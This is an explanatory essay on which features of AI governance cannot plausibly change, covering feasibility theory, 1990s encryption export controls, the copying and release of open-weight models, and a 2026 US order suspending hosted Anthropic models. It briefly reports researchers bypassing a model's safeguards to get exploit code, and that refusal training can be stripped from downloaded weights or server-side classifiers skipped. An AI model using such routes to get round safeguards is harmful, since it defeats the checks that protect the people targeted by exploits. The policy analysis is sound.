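# Features of AI That Governance Policy Cannot Plausibly Alter

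## What it means for policy to be unable to change a feature of AI

AI governance consists of the laws, treaties, technical standards and company rules meant to steer how developers build AI and how people use it. Writers on the subject often say that governance cannot change some features of the technology. They frequently name four: anyone can copy a released model for almost nothing, general-purpose models can be used for good or harm, a given ability requires less and less computing power, and people in many countries know how to build these systems. Governments have to plan around features they cannot change, but a government that wrongly believes it cannot change a feature may give up a useful policy.

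Whether policy can change a feature of AI matters most when people compare AI with weapons. Governments have restrained nuclear, chemical and biological weapons imperfectly, but well enough that researchers keep studying what made restraint possible. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that look to nuclear history for lessons about AI. Critics cited in the review point out that AI has thousands of uses while a warhead has one, that AI is digital and hard to detect, that actors outside government do much of the research, that experts disagree about the dangers, and that the technology moves fast and in uncertain directions. Hatz thinks differences can be as instructive as similarities, because it is useful to learn that a nuclear policy would fail for AI. That is true, but what a government should do next depends on why the policy would fail. If a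 condition that helped with uranium is missing for AI because nobody has built it yet, the government should build it. If it is missing because of how software works, the government should stop seeking a treaty that depends on it and try something else.

In the preliminary working paper *The Tragedy of Productivity*, Dasdan (2025) compares AI with older weapons on eight conditions that matter for arms control and finds that AI fares worst on all of them.

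| Condition | Chemical and biological weapons | Nuclear weapons | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic value | Limited, military | High, military | Extreme, military and economic |
| Telling civilian from military work | Partly possible | Possible, through uranium enrichment levels | Impossible |
| Verification | Facilities leave traces | Inspectors can detect materials | Software escapes observation |
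| Reputation | Taboo | Stigma, with some prestige | Prestige |
| Barriers to entry | Moderate | Very high | Low and falling |
| Substitutes | Conventional weapons | Conventional weapons | None |
| Time to build institutions | Decades | Decades | Years |
| Motives | Military | Military | Military and economic at once |

Some entries in the table are doubtful. Biological weapons are listed as observable, yet Dasdan also cites research finding that failures of verification left the Biological Weapons Convention largely ineffective. Barriers to entry are listed as "low", but a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, which is low only compared with the billions a nuclear programme costs. A bigger problem is that the right-hand column mixes features that policy cannot change with features that it might. No law can make software emit radiation, but prestige is an attitude, and people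 who built a taboo on poison gas could in principle build another.

### How developers build, run and release a model

Most of the AI systems in these debates are large neural networks, programs (called models) whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. The weights start out random, so the model's output is gibberish at first. To train the model, a developer splits a vast body of text into short pieces called tokens and has the model predict each token from the ones before it. After every batch of predictions, the training software measures the error, calculates whether raising or lowering each weight slightly would have reduced it, and adjusts the weight a little in that direction. Over trillions of tokens the predictions become good, which requires the model to absorb grammar, facts and a fair amount of reasoning. Developers then train it further on example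 answers and graded attempts at tasks, until it follows instructions and can do things like write working code.

All this takes compute, or computing power. People measure the compute a task uses in arithmetic operations, and the compute available in chips. By a common rule of thumb, training a network that uses all its weights on every token takes six operations per weight per token. A model with 100 billion weights trained on 15 trillion tokens of text then needs about 6 × 100 billion × 15 trillion operations, or 9 × 10^24, which takes thousands of specialised chips weeks. Algorithmic efficiency is how much ability developers get from a given amount of compute through better methods and data, not counting gains from better chips.

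Training produces a file. At two bytes per weight, the example model takes up 200 gigabytes, which fits on a pocket-sized drive. Running the finished model, called inference, takes roughly two operations per weight per token. At that rate, the whole training run used as much arithmetic as producing 45 trillion tokens of output would. Someone who obtains the file can skip training and needs only enough computation for inference, though a large model still requires powerful hardware.

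A hosted model stays on the servers of its developer or a partner. Users send it requests, and the company can log or refuse those requests or withdraw the model. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, so anyone can download them, run them and train them further. The frontier consists of the most capable models at a given time. The lag is the time between a frontier model first showing an ability and an open-weight model matching it.

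*Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (Makrehchi, 2025) contrasts nuclear fission, which needs rare materials and complex infrastructure, with AI models, which spread cheaply once someone has released the weights. Any file can be copied perfectly, but a model's weights are on the public internet because someone decided to put them there.

### Four questions to ask of any "cannot"

Whether policy can change a feature of AI depends partly on which governments are acting. The United States could forbid its own companies to publish model weights, but a developer in Hangzhou would still be free to publish them. So the supply of strong open-weight models might be beyond the power of one state, partly within the power of several acting together, and well within the power of all of them. Claims about what "policy" cannot do usually don't specify which governments they mean, and so confuse a limit on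 the United States with a limit on governments in general.

Whether policy can change a feature also depends on how long the change must last. A six-month delay is a failure if the goal is a permanent barrier, but it is valuable to someone who needs half a year to repair hospital software. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists writing for the Knight First Amendment Institute, estimate that publicly available AI trails the frontier by a few months at most. They conclude that governments should invest in resilience, society's capacity to withstand and recover from harm regardless of who has the technology. They also grant that testing models before deployment, if done well, could give defenders more time to prepare. They therefore think governments can influence the gap slightly, but not enough to rely on.

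Whether a policy is plausible also depends on what people would have to give up for it, and money is the least important part. It is physically possible for a government to stop a great deal of private copying by searching every computer in the country, but almost no one would call that plausible, because it would destroy too much that people value. Anyone who says a feature is beyond policy is assuming a limit on acceptable losses and ought to state it, because the higher the limit, the fewer features are beyond policy.

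A claim that policy cannot change a feature of AI may concern the feature's level, its rate of change or only its direction. Suppose the compute required for some ability falls to a third of its former value each year, reaching 1/243 of its starting value after five years. A one-off measure that triples the compute an evader needs would delay the decline by one year without changing its rate. A measure that slowed the yearly fall to one half would leave the requirement at 1/32 after five years, more than seven times as high as otherwise, and the gap would keep growing. Under either measure, the requirement still falls. So it may be true that governments can't stop compute requirements from falling, but false that they can't affect when a dangerous ability needs little compute. People often infer the second claim from the first.

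For a given set of governments, period and cost ceiling, a feature whose course over time can be measured is a fixed feature if it would follow the same course under every policy those governments could plausibly adopt and keep up. It is a contingent feature if at least one such policy would change its level, rate or direction by enough to matter. Some features are fixed after an event, which with AI is often a release. They are contingent until then because a policy can still prevent them, but nobody can undo them later.

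The phrase "keep up" matters because a policy may change a feature only temporarily, as when the next government repeals a ban or firms learn to evade it within a year. Whether a temporary change counts depends on the answer to the question about time.

People also use "cannot" for different kinds of obstacle. The strictest is physical or logical impossibility. For example, no statute can make copying a file use up the original. Another is irreversibility, which depends on timing. A law or the developer's own decision can keep model weights private before they are published, but a week after publication there may be copies on thousands of machines that no one can list, let alone erase. A third is prohibitive cost, which people often present as impossibility. Dasdan calls it structurally impossible to restrict military AI while permitting civilian AI, because the same models and chips serve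 both. But Dasdan then argues that a state would have to stop both, and that stopping civilian AI would ruin its productivity. That argument is about cost, and though it may be a good one, it would fail if a narrower restriction cost little enough.

The last sense is unwillingness, and most of Dasdan's case rests on it. Dasdan models AI development as a prisoner's dilemma with many players. Each laboratory or state does better by racing ahead whether or not the others hold back, so they all race, though all of them would be better off if everyone held back. This does not imply that a state lacks the power to slow down. Dasdan describes coordination as structurally difficult, not impossible in principle, and names observations that would refute the theory, such as a verified voluntary pause of a year or more by the major developers or a global cap on compute that nobody breaks.

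Policy cannot change a feature of AI if changing it is impossible, or if an event has already made it irreversible. If a change is possible but prohibitively expensive, the feature counts as fixed only for policies that cost less than a stated limit. It is harder to classify a feature that policy could change but nobody is willing to change, because a plausible policy must in some sense be one that somebody might adopt.

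### Why "nobody will do it" differs from "it cannot be done"

Political philosophers have studied this problem under the name of feasibility for about fifteen years. Gilabert and Lawford-Smith, in *Political Feasibility* (2012), treat it as a relation between agents, the actions and outcomes they pursue, and a historical context. They propose a categorical test that rules proposals out and a comparative test that ranks the rest.

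Lawford-Smith (2012), in *Understanding Political Feasibility*, states the tests as probabilities. An outcome O is feasible in the yes-or-no sense if some agent has an available action A such that P(O | A) > 0. Its degree of feasibility is P(O | best A), where best A is the best action available to any agent. Hard constraints, such as the laws of logic and nature, make the probability zero. Soft constraints, which include economic conditions, institutions and culture, only lower it. Some hard constraints lapse with time. For example, someone who speaks no Portuguese today cannot hold a conversation in it today, but can enrol in a class.

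The feasibility of an outcome can be measured by its chance of happening if an actor makes its best move. Suppose one state's best move has a one-in-ten chance of keeping a certain kind of model unpublished for five years, and an alliance's best move has an even chance. The outcome is possible for both, but five times as feasible for the alliance. By this measure, a feature is fixed if it has almost no chance of changing even when the governments in question make their best move.

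An alliance can make a change feasible only if the alliance exists. In Lawford-Smith's example, a vineyard's grapes will soon rot. A fruit-pickers' union can save the harvest, but the same number of strangers with no way of making a decision together cannot, even if each of them could pick a row. The effect of a race between AI developers on feasibility is best understood in the same way. Each state can restrain its own firms, and a body that could coordinate the states might restrain all of them, but the states are now closer to the strangers than to the union. Whether they could form such a body is a separate question of feasibility, with its own probability.

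Lawford-Smith calculates how feasible an action is on the assumption that the agent chooses it, because a person's unwillingness to do what they ought is no reason to withdraw the demand. The agent's own reluctance therefore doesn't count, but other people's does, because it is part of the circumstances in which the agent acts. It is highly feasible for Kim Jong-un to let North Koreans leave, but not very feasible for Australia to take them in, since Australia can't open the North Korean border. Southwood, in *The feasibility issue*, also distinguishes what people will do from what they can do. For example, Australia could invade Tuvalu, though it is virtually certain not to. Southwood adds that an extremely costly option may still deserve serious thought when every alternative is worse, whereas an infeasible one does not.

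David Wiens objects in *Analyzing Feasibility Constraints* that assuming agents try hides whatever stops them from trying, which is what many ordinary judgments of feasibility are about. Southwood makes a similar point with an example in which the swimmer Michael Phelps would succeed in rescuing someone if he tried, but has such a phobia of jellyfish that he cannot bring himself to enter the water. It is then unclear whether the rescue is feasible. Governments can be in a similar position. Kapoor and Narayanan describe a United States in which decades of accumulating veto points have weakened the federal government's ability to carry out ordinary policy. A legislature that can't pass a bill most of its members favour seems closer to Phelps than to a person who is merely unwilling to act.

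Wiens also doubts the distinction between hard and soft constraints, because money, institutions and motivation are all finite. Silva (2019), in *The Two-Dimensional Analysis of Feasibility*, answers that the distinction depends on the resources available to a particular agent. Campaigners for US health reform need years and a lot of money to shift opinion, but members of Congress need only vote for the bill. This seems right, and it suggests how to treat deadlock. A blocked legislature is an outside circumstance that lowers the chance of success for a president or a single agency, but it is the state's own failure to act when the agent is the state as a whole.

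*A Multifunctional Account of Political Feasibility* (Carey 2025) argues that people use feasibility judgments for several purposes, each of which requires different facts. To assign blame, one asks whether somebody would succeed if they tried, but to predict what will happen, one must also ask how likely they are to try. If campaigners against the death penalty know that voters respond to the cost of executions and not to arguments about dignity, they would be foolish to ignore this, even if the voters deserve criticism for it.

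An adviser in Washington who calls a limit on open-weight models politically impossible may be making a sound forecast, but a senator with a vote on the matter who says the same thing is making an excuse. The sensible rule for deciding whether a feature of AI is fixed is to assume that the governments named in the claim try to change it, take everyone else's likely behaviour as given, and estimate separately how likely those governments are to try. The drawback is that this rule will class as contingent some features that no government will try to change.

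### A worked case: US controls on encryption in the 1990s

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. For much of the twentieth century, armies and intelligence services had the best methods almost to themselves. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the idea of public-key cryptography, in which each person hands out one key for scrambling messages and keeps a linked key for unscrambling them. This let people who had never met write to each other in secret. *Doomed to Repeat History?* (Kehl, Wilson and Bankston, 2015) describes the twenty-year struggle that followed, which participants named the Crypto Wars.

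The US government tried to control strong encryption both at home and abroad. In 1993 the White House proposed the Clipper Chip, which would encrypt phone calls strongly while the government held a copy of each chip's key. The computer scientist Matt Blaze found a flaw in it in 1994, and the plan collapsed under opposition from industry and civil-liberties groups. Until 1996 the government also classed encryption tools as munitions and capped the length of the keys that American firms could export. Longer keys are harder to guess because each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, so a 56-bit key has 65,536 times as many possibilities as a 40-bit one. According to Kehl and colleagues, the government kept these limits to delay the spread of strong encryption overseas.

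When the US restricted encryption exports in the 1990s, copying a program cost almost nothing, and Congress could not change that. The mathematics became impossible to withdraw once Diffie and Hellman had published it and other cryptographers had read it. The export rules were a choice, and sometimes an odd one. Officials let the engineer Phil Karn export a textbook with encryption code printed in it but refused permission for a disk holding the same code.

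The choice led many firms to sell weaker versions of their products abroad and others to stay out of foreign markets. So for some years American policy held down the level of protection in the software that ordinary people bought. It is much harder to tell how far the policy delayed determined users. *A Milestone in Encryption Control* judges that by the early 1990s the controls were increasingly ineffective at stopping the spread of cryptography, and Kehl and colleagues point to the strong foreign products already on sale. Kehl and colleagues advocate strong encryption, so they have good reason to stress the failures. But they also report the weaker export versions, which are evidence that the controls had some effect.

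The government dismantled its limits on encryption exports in stages. In 1996 President Clinton ordered most commercial encryption moved from the munitions list to the Commerce Department's list, and the Bureau of Export Administration's *Encryption Items Transferred From the U.S. Munitions List* (1996) put the order into effect that December. For a while officials offered to let firms export encryption with longer keys if they kept copies of the keys for the authorities, but they later dropped that condition. In September 1999 the White House announced that it would end nearly all export limits on retail encryption products.

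Kapoor and Narayanan credit a combination of court rulings and executive action for the loosening of American export controls on encryption. In May 1999 a federal appeals panel sided with Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician who had sued for the right to publish his encryption code, and held that the licensing rules violated the First Amendment. The court withdrew that opinion in the autumn to rehear the case, but the government changed the rules before it could. Commercial pressure probably mattered more than the courts. By the mid-1990s experts projected billions of dollars in losses to American firms, and buyers abroad could get strong products elsewhere. When the new rules came out, officials noted that exporters feared the European Union might ease its own limits on trade in encryption, and promised to keep American firms from falling behind if it did.

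Free copying can't by itself explain when the controls ended, because copying was already nearly free when the government was defending them in 1993. Free copying made the controls leaky, and the growing drawbacks of keeping them led the government to end them, though it could have kept them. The four questions lead to a similar conclusion. One state acting alone could not control the foreign supply. Over a few years it could limit the strength of exported products, though the drawbacks grew every year, and it affected how fast strong encryption spread without changing the direction.

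The government still kept some controls. *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000), which the Bureau of Export Administration published that January, let American firms export encryption of any key length to private buyers, in most cases after a technical review, but required a licence for sales of non-retail products to foreign governments. The embargo on seven states, including Iran and North Korea, stayed in place. In October the Bureau dropped the distinction between government and private buyers for the European Union and eight other countries.

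Officials kept much less control over source code that people gave away. The author had to email the Bureau the web address, or a copy of the code, by the time of publication. Anyone with an internet connection in an embargoed country could then download it, and the Bureau stated that posting code where this might happen would not count as knowingly making a prohibited export.

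## Copying released model weights, and the decision to release them

Nobody can recall a published file, as the history of free encryption code suggests, and this is usually what people mean when they say that governance cannot contain open-weight models. But governments can forbid developers from publishing weights, so policy might have a large effect on which weights developers publish even if it has no effect on the copying of published ones.

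### What a copy costs

Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, puts the weights of the top open models at around 1 terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. A fast home or office connection carries a billion bits per second, so the download takes 8,000 seconds, a little over two hours. At a tenth of that speed it takes 22 hours. A drive that holds the file costs between a few tens of dollars and a couple of hundred, and online storage at two cents per gigabyte costs $20 a month. If the developer spent $100 million on training, a copy on a $100 drive costs a millionth as much.

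Anyone who has a copy can pass it on. If everyone with a copy sent it to one new person each round over a billion-bit-per-second line, the number of copies would double about every two and a quarter hours. One copy would become 1,024 after ten rounds, in less than a day, and over a million after twenty, in less than two days. In practice most people download models from a few large websites, so the real numbers don't double this neatly. The spread is limited by how many people want a copy and can do something with it, and clearly not by bandwidth.

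Models are getting bigger, but this makes little difference to how easily they can be copied. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion weights. Govrin's *Who Seeds the Intelligence, Seeds the Rules* called it the largest open-weight model ever shipped. The file's size depends on how precisely each weight is stored. At two bytes per weight it is 5.6 terabytes and takes about twelve and a half hours to download at one gigabit per second. At half a byte per weight, which loses some accuracy, it is 1.4 terabytes and takes about three hours. Running a model costs far more than downloading it. Webster's *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (2026) notes that the most capable open models can need millions of dollars' worth of hardware to work at full capacity.

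Hardly anyone would accept a search of every private computer, so no group of governments, even all of them together, can change how easy it is to copy released weights. Licence terms don't change this either. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) gives the example of Meta, whose licence ruled out military use but whose models allegedly served Chinese military purposes.

### Why nobody can prove that a model is gone

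Convincing a rival that no copy of a model's weights remains is much harder than deleting the file, and Barnett calls it an unsolved problem. Developers train models on thousands of chips, many of which hold the same weights at the same time, and the training software repeatedly saves snapshots of the weights, called checkpoints. An inspector would have to account for all of these copies. Tamper-proof logs of the training run would help. But people can sometimes extract data from a chip by measuring physical effects such as its power consumption, and Barnett points out that a developer could do this to its own secure hardware much more easily than an outsider could.

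Nuclear inspectors can compare the amount of uranium that went into a plant with the amount they find there. Model weights have no fixed total to check against, so inspectors who watch a company wipe 400 drives still don't know whether it has another copy.

Barnett therefore counts training a catastrophically dangerous model, even one that nobody releases, among the developments that are almost impossible to reverse. This seems right for a treaty between states that distrust each other, since each would have to assume that the other had kept a copy. For most other purposes it seems too strict. A bank worried about break-ins is much safer if the model sits in one company's data centre than on a public website, whether or not anyone can prove how many copies the company has. A government that can inspect and prosecute the company can also tolerate some doubt. Barnett also considers weights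 that a developer shares with a limited group. Authorities might stop those from spreading further, but they would find it extremely difficult to confirm that they had.

Weights can also get out without the developer deciding to release them. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2024), a Washington think tank, reports that closed-model companies invest vast resources in preventing the theft of their weights, because no developer can watch for dangerous uses of a model that runs on someone else's hardware. If a thief posts the weights online, the release is as irreversible as if the developer had published them. A government that wants to control whether a model becomes public therefore has to consider the developer's security as well as its intentions.

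Once the weights are released, the developer also loses control over how the model behaves. Developers train models to refuse certain requests, but anyone who has the weights can remove the refusals with further training. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, says that this sometimes takes only minutes. Özcan and colleagues cite research in which well-meaning users accidentally weakened a model's safety training while adapting it to a harmless task. If the developer filters dangerous material out of the training data, users have more trouble putting it back, though filtering also has limits.

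### How the US government switched off a hosted model in June 2026

A hosted model can be withdrawn, and in June 2026 the US government had one withdrawn within hours. Anthropic had released two versions of the same underlying model on June 9. Claude Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of partners for defensive cybersecurity. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company received the order at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday, June 12.

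Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick issued the order. News Times' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026) quotes his letter, which required the company, until further notice, to get an individual licence before exporting either model to any destination or transferring it to any "foreign person" wherever located. That covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign staff. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

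Lutnick said he was worried that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might obtain the models, according to Freifeld of Reuters. Anthropic said the letter gave no specifics. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic then tried the same tasks on other models. Several less capable ones, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested could produce the exploit demonstration. Anthropic had an interest in this result, but it named the models, so outsiders could check it.

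The government lifted the controls in two steps. On June 26 it dropped the licence requirement for supplying Mythos 5 to approved entities, which were named in an annex to a second letter, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) adds that the exemption covered Anthropic's foreign employees but left Fable 5 under control. On June 30 the government lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 became available again the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, to block the reported technique. Anthropic says the classifier stops the technique in over 99% of cases but also flags harmless requests more often. The company also promised the government earlier access to future models for testing.

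If Anthropic had published the weights on June 9, Lutnick could have made it take the file down on June 12, but everyone who had downloaded a copy would have kept it. The new classifier would have been useless because it runs on a server between the user and the model, and anyone running the weights on their own hardware can leave it out. The government also could not have chosen who regained access first. It restored access to the hosted version of Mythos 5 before Fable 5, although Mythos 5 was the more dangerous of the two, because it could restrict Mythos 5 to organisations it trusted.

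*Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026), a commentary in Foreign Policy In Focus, concludes that the restriction was hard to sustain while comparable capabilities remained available elsewhere. That was a good reason for the government to change its mind, but the controls worked in the sense that, for more than two weeks, nobody outside could use Fable 5. Availability elsewhere depends on what other developers have published or offer for sale. If no other model had been able to do what Fable 5 did, the same order would have been much easier to defend.

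When the government switches off hosted models, it makes models it can't switch off more attractive, and doing so often will push some users towards them. The government may not have anticipated this. An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, describes a loss of trust among AI users around the world. A leading Japanese AI lab advertised its new model as offering frontier capability without the risk of export controls, and Palantir, an American defence contractor, advised customers to use open-weight models so that they could control their own fate.

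Lawyers also doubted that Commerce had the power to do this. American export rules cover the transfer of controlled technology, including its release to a foreigner in the United States (a "deemed export"). Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that a Fable user only sends a prompt and gets an answer, without seeing the weights or the code. Mayer Brown cites advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 in which the department did not treat remote access to cloud software as an export. Congress was considering a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, to grant power over remote access to controlled items, which suggests that its sponsors thought the department lacked it. The Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026) published a letter dated June 18 that called the order a significant new application of export-control authorities. On June 23, a customer with employees in Canada sued.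 The government lifted the controls a week later.

Export law therefore applies most firmly to companies sending secret weights abroad, which governments rarely need to stop. It applies less firmly to hosted access, which governments can cut off in an evening, and least firmly to published weights. The rules exempt software that has already been widely disseminated. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule requiring a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but as Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* explains, the rule left out open-weight models. The Trump administration dropped the rule that May. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* attributes the omission to the impossibility of containing published weights. That reason only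 justifies leaving out weights that are already public, and a rule could still require a licence before first publication.

### What a ban on open weights could reach

Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, accepts that developers lose control of model weights when they publish them, but argues that export controls can still work if governments apply them at the right chokepoints. Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers (2026), in *Where the Weight Lies*, ask what a ban on open-weight models would look like and whether anyone could implement it. Both answers depend on who the ban applies to.

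| Whom a US ban addresses | What it could do | What would escape |
|---|---|---|
| American developers | Stop a release before it happens | Weights already public, stolen weights |
| Websites that store models | Remove the files and refuse new uploads | Sites abroad, direct sharing between users |
| Cloud companies | Refuse to run a listed model for customers | Foreign clouds, private machines, altered versions nobody recognises |
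| American businesses | Deter open use through fines and audits | Firms willing to hide it |
| Private holders of copies | Punish the few whom police find | Nearly all the copies |
| Foreign developers | Shut them out of the US market | Publication abroad |

MacCarthy thinks this is enough to be useful. He opposes a general ban on open-weight models but wants safety reviews for all powerful models, and thinks the reviews must be backed by a ban on models that fail. He quotes the AI reporter Tony Peng, who says a US ban would only stop legitimate companies and researchers, while bad actors abroad would download the weights anyway. MacCarthy replies that people usually get the weights from a site like Hugging Face, where developers post their models, or run them on machines rented from companies like Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and US law reaches all of these. A banned model would survive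 underground, but ordinary companies and users would avoid it, as they avoid other black-market goods.

He compares this with gun control, but the analogy is weak because when police seize a gun, there is one gun fewer. His other examples, copyright infringement and child sexual abuse material, are better because they also involve files. Governments have never eliminated either, yet few people conclude that the laws against them are pointless. How well the comparison applies to AI depends on how many people it takes to do the harm.

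Suppose 100,000 people would download a dangerous model from an open website, and ten of them would try to use it for an attack. If the government bans the model and the large websites remove it, this stops 95% of ordinary users but only half of the ten attackers, since they try harder. Peng is then right that the ban mostly affects legitimate users. Whether it's worth it depends on how likely each attacker is to succeed. If each has a 5% chance, the ban reduces the chance that at least one succeeds from 40% to 23%. If each has a 50% chance, it reduces it only from 99.9% to 97%, which is almost no improvement. A ban therefore helps most against attacks that are difficult even with the model. These numbers are invented, but they show why people who agree about how many users would get around a ban can still disagree about whether to have one.

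The largest models are probably easier to restrict through cloud companies than through the websites that host the weights, since few people own the hardware to run them. But a cloud company has to recognise a model to block it, and a customer can alter and rename the model. Smaller models can run on a personal computer without the cloud.

MacCarthy also argues that reviews of open models aren't pointless just because users can remove the safeguards, since users can also remove them from closed models, by further training or by training another model on a closed model's answers. This is less convincing, because a company that hosts its model may notice and cut the user off, and it can repair the safeguards for everyone else. It can do neither with a downloaded model. A review before release is still worthwhile, mainly because it can lead to a decision not to release, so the tests should measure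 what the model can do with its safeguards removed.

### Licences and the First Amendment

In the United States, a rule that stops publication in advance faces challenges under free-speech law, as the licensing of encryption code did when Daniel Bernstein sued. Lawyers disagree about whether weights count as speech. One Lawfare article argues that they don't because they serve only as instructions for a machine. It contrasts them with source code, which courts in the 1990s gave some protection because people write it partly to express ideas to each other. Another Lawfare article argues that a language model has a strong claim to protection because developers build it from human expression and it models expression. On that view, a rule about language models would face strict scrutiny, meaning the government must show a compelling interest and use the least restrictive means that serve it.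 Some rules could pass this test, but a blanket ban on publishing would struggle to.

The argument that weights aren't speech seems somewhat stronger, because nobody can read a trillion numbers and learn what someone meant by them. But researchers do study weights, and publishing them is a normal way to share scientific results. Vagle's *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* treats the question as unsettled and recommends building First Amendment protections into any licensing regime regardless. In practice that would probably mean published criteria, short deadlines, reasons for each refusal and quick access to a court. The June directive, which gave no details and took effect at once, had none of these.

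A licensing law designed like this might survive a court challenge. If an American court struck it down by ruling that weights are speech, the ruling would not bind other governments or stop American companies from keeping their own weights private.

### Policy in Washington and Beijing at the end of 2026

American policy on open-weight models has moved back and forth. In August 2025, the White House official Michael Kratsios said that Washington had been debating a ban on them a year earlier, but that the Trump administration wanted America to export them (Export Compliance Daily, 2025). By July 2026 the administration was reportedly weighing restrictions on Chinese models. The Open Source Initiative's *Openness Made All of This Possible* lists trade block-lists, security warnings and a possible executive order among the measures under discussion.

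Industry objected quickly. On July 24, Microsoft posted a joint letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). SiliconANGLE lists Nvidia, IBM, Mozilla and Meta among the other signatories. In the August version, they concede the main point, that weights are beyond the developer's control after release and modified versions are "difficult to trace or reverse". They still oppose a prohibition, arguing that attackers will use advanced AI and defenders need models of comparable ability that they can run and adapt themselves.

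Most of the signatories would profit from this, since Nvidia sells the chips people need to run their own models and Meta publishes models. But the June directive gives their argument some support. Organisations that were using Mythos 5 for cyber defence lost it in one evening because of a dispute that did not involve them, while an organisation that held the weights would have kept access. The argument is weaker for a model whose main effect is to help attackers. Defenders could get such a model first through restricted hosted access, as the government allowed on June 26.

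Brookings' *Why Open-Weight Models Are Crucial for American AI Leadership* argues against banning Chinese models on other grounds, saying that bans reduce the incentive to innovate and invite retaliation, as with US tariffs on Chinese electric cars, which raised prices for Americans. This argument would weaken if the models became dangerous enough to outweigh those harms.

MacCarthy says the government's voluntary review programme for powerful models apparently excludes open-weight models. In August he still hoped Congress would make such reviews permanent and mandatory. On December 2, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models* (Dille, 2026) reported that the Business Software Alliance was lobbying Congress to keep the models available. So at the start of December, Americans could still download open-weight models, and companies were still fighting over a possible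 restriction.

China matters more for the supply because, as Hedlin (2026) notes in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese. Webster is certain that Beijing could stop Chinese companies from releasing weights, by legal or other means, and infers that officials have not so far regarded the open release of models like Kimi K3 as an unacceptable risk. China also gains from open release. Open models have put Chinese technology into workflows around the world and helped Chinese start-ups attract investment and talent, and they compete with expensive American products. Chinese companies have trouble getting enough chips to serve all their users, so it is convenient for them to let users run the models themselves.

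Companies have their own reasons for releasing model weights, and those reasons may not last. A Lawfare article quotes Zixuan Li of the Chinese company Z.ai, who said that it was necessary to be open "right now" for people to use their models. A company that releases its models to gain recognition may stop once it is well known.

Webster disagrees with listeners who concluded that Xi Jinping had committed China to open weights when he called for encouraging open source in a July 2026 speech in Shanghai. Xi also called for security and controllability and for measures against loss of control, and Chinese policy documents have paired development with security for years. Webster doubts that fear of dissidents would cause a clampdown on open weights, because the state already monitors the platforms on which they would have to organise. He thinks cyberattacks on Chinese interests are a more likely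 trigger. CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* reports that in October Beijing announced draft export controls that signalled a potential shift away from its long embrace of open models. If Beijing adopts them, the largest source of capable open-weight models could shrink without any action by the United States.

### Whether one state can decide for the rest

Theft aside, the developer's decision to publish the weights makes their spread irreversible. After that, policy can only make the model harder to find or run. A single government controls that decision only for its own developers.

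A state can decide whether an AI capability is released to the world while only its own developers have that capability. The United States is roughly in this position at the frontier, but its lead in any one capability is short. According to Hedlin, the UK's AI Security Institute estimated in July 2026 that the leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber capabilities. Since American companies already keep their best models closed, an American ban on open weights would add little to this delay. It would mostly remove weaker American models and leave users with Chinese ones. Hedlin would rather have the government help develop safer open-weight models, which would not stop Chinese releases but might change which models people choose.

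Preventing a release becomes harder as more countries become able to build comparable models. Suppose five states had developers who could match a dangerous model, and each state had an 80% chance of keeping its developers from publishing for a year. If the chances are independent, all five would succeed only 33% of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). Cooperation helps mainly by raising the 80%, or by linking the states' decisions so that each holds back because the others do. MacCarthy proposes to start with China, on risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons where the two countries' interests overlap. He would admit to the US market only models that pass American safety reviews, which gives foreign developers a reason to comply. This would work better on companies that want American customers than on those that publish for prestige.

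A government that wants to prevent a release may also have very little time. According to *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026), Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026 and published its weights on July 27. During those eleven days, Beijing could have kept the weights private by ordering one company not to release them.

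## Whether the cost of computing power limits how far copied models spread

A model does good or harm only when somebody runs it, often in many copies at once, and hardly any of the people who downloaded Kimi K3's weights in July 2026 could have run it on a machine they owned. People who say that nobody can contain AI because it is software tend to overlook this need for hardware. Sharma similarly argues that countries adopting Chinese models get the weights for free but cannot use them without chips, data centres and other components that are far more expensive.

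Storing a copied model costs about as much as a hard drive. Running one copy costs much more, and running enough copies to matter can cost a billion dollars a year.

### The price of one copy and of a thousand agents

Large models run on accelerators, specialised chips that do many multiplications in parallel. Each accelerator has its own high-bandwidth memory beside the processor. The weights have to stay in that memory while the model runs, because the chip rereads them for every step of output. So the first thing to work out is how many chips it takes to hold the weights.

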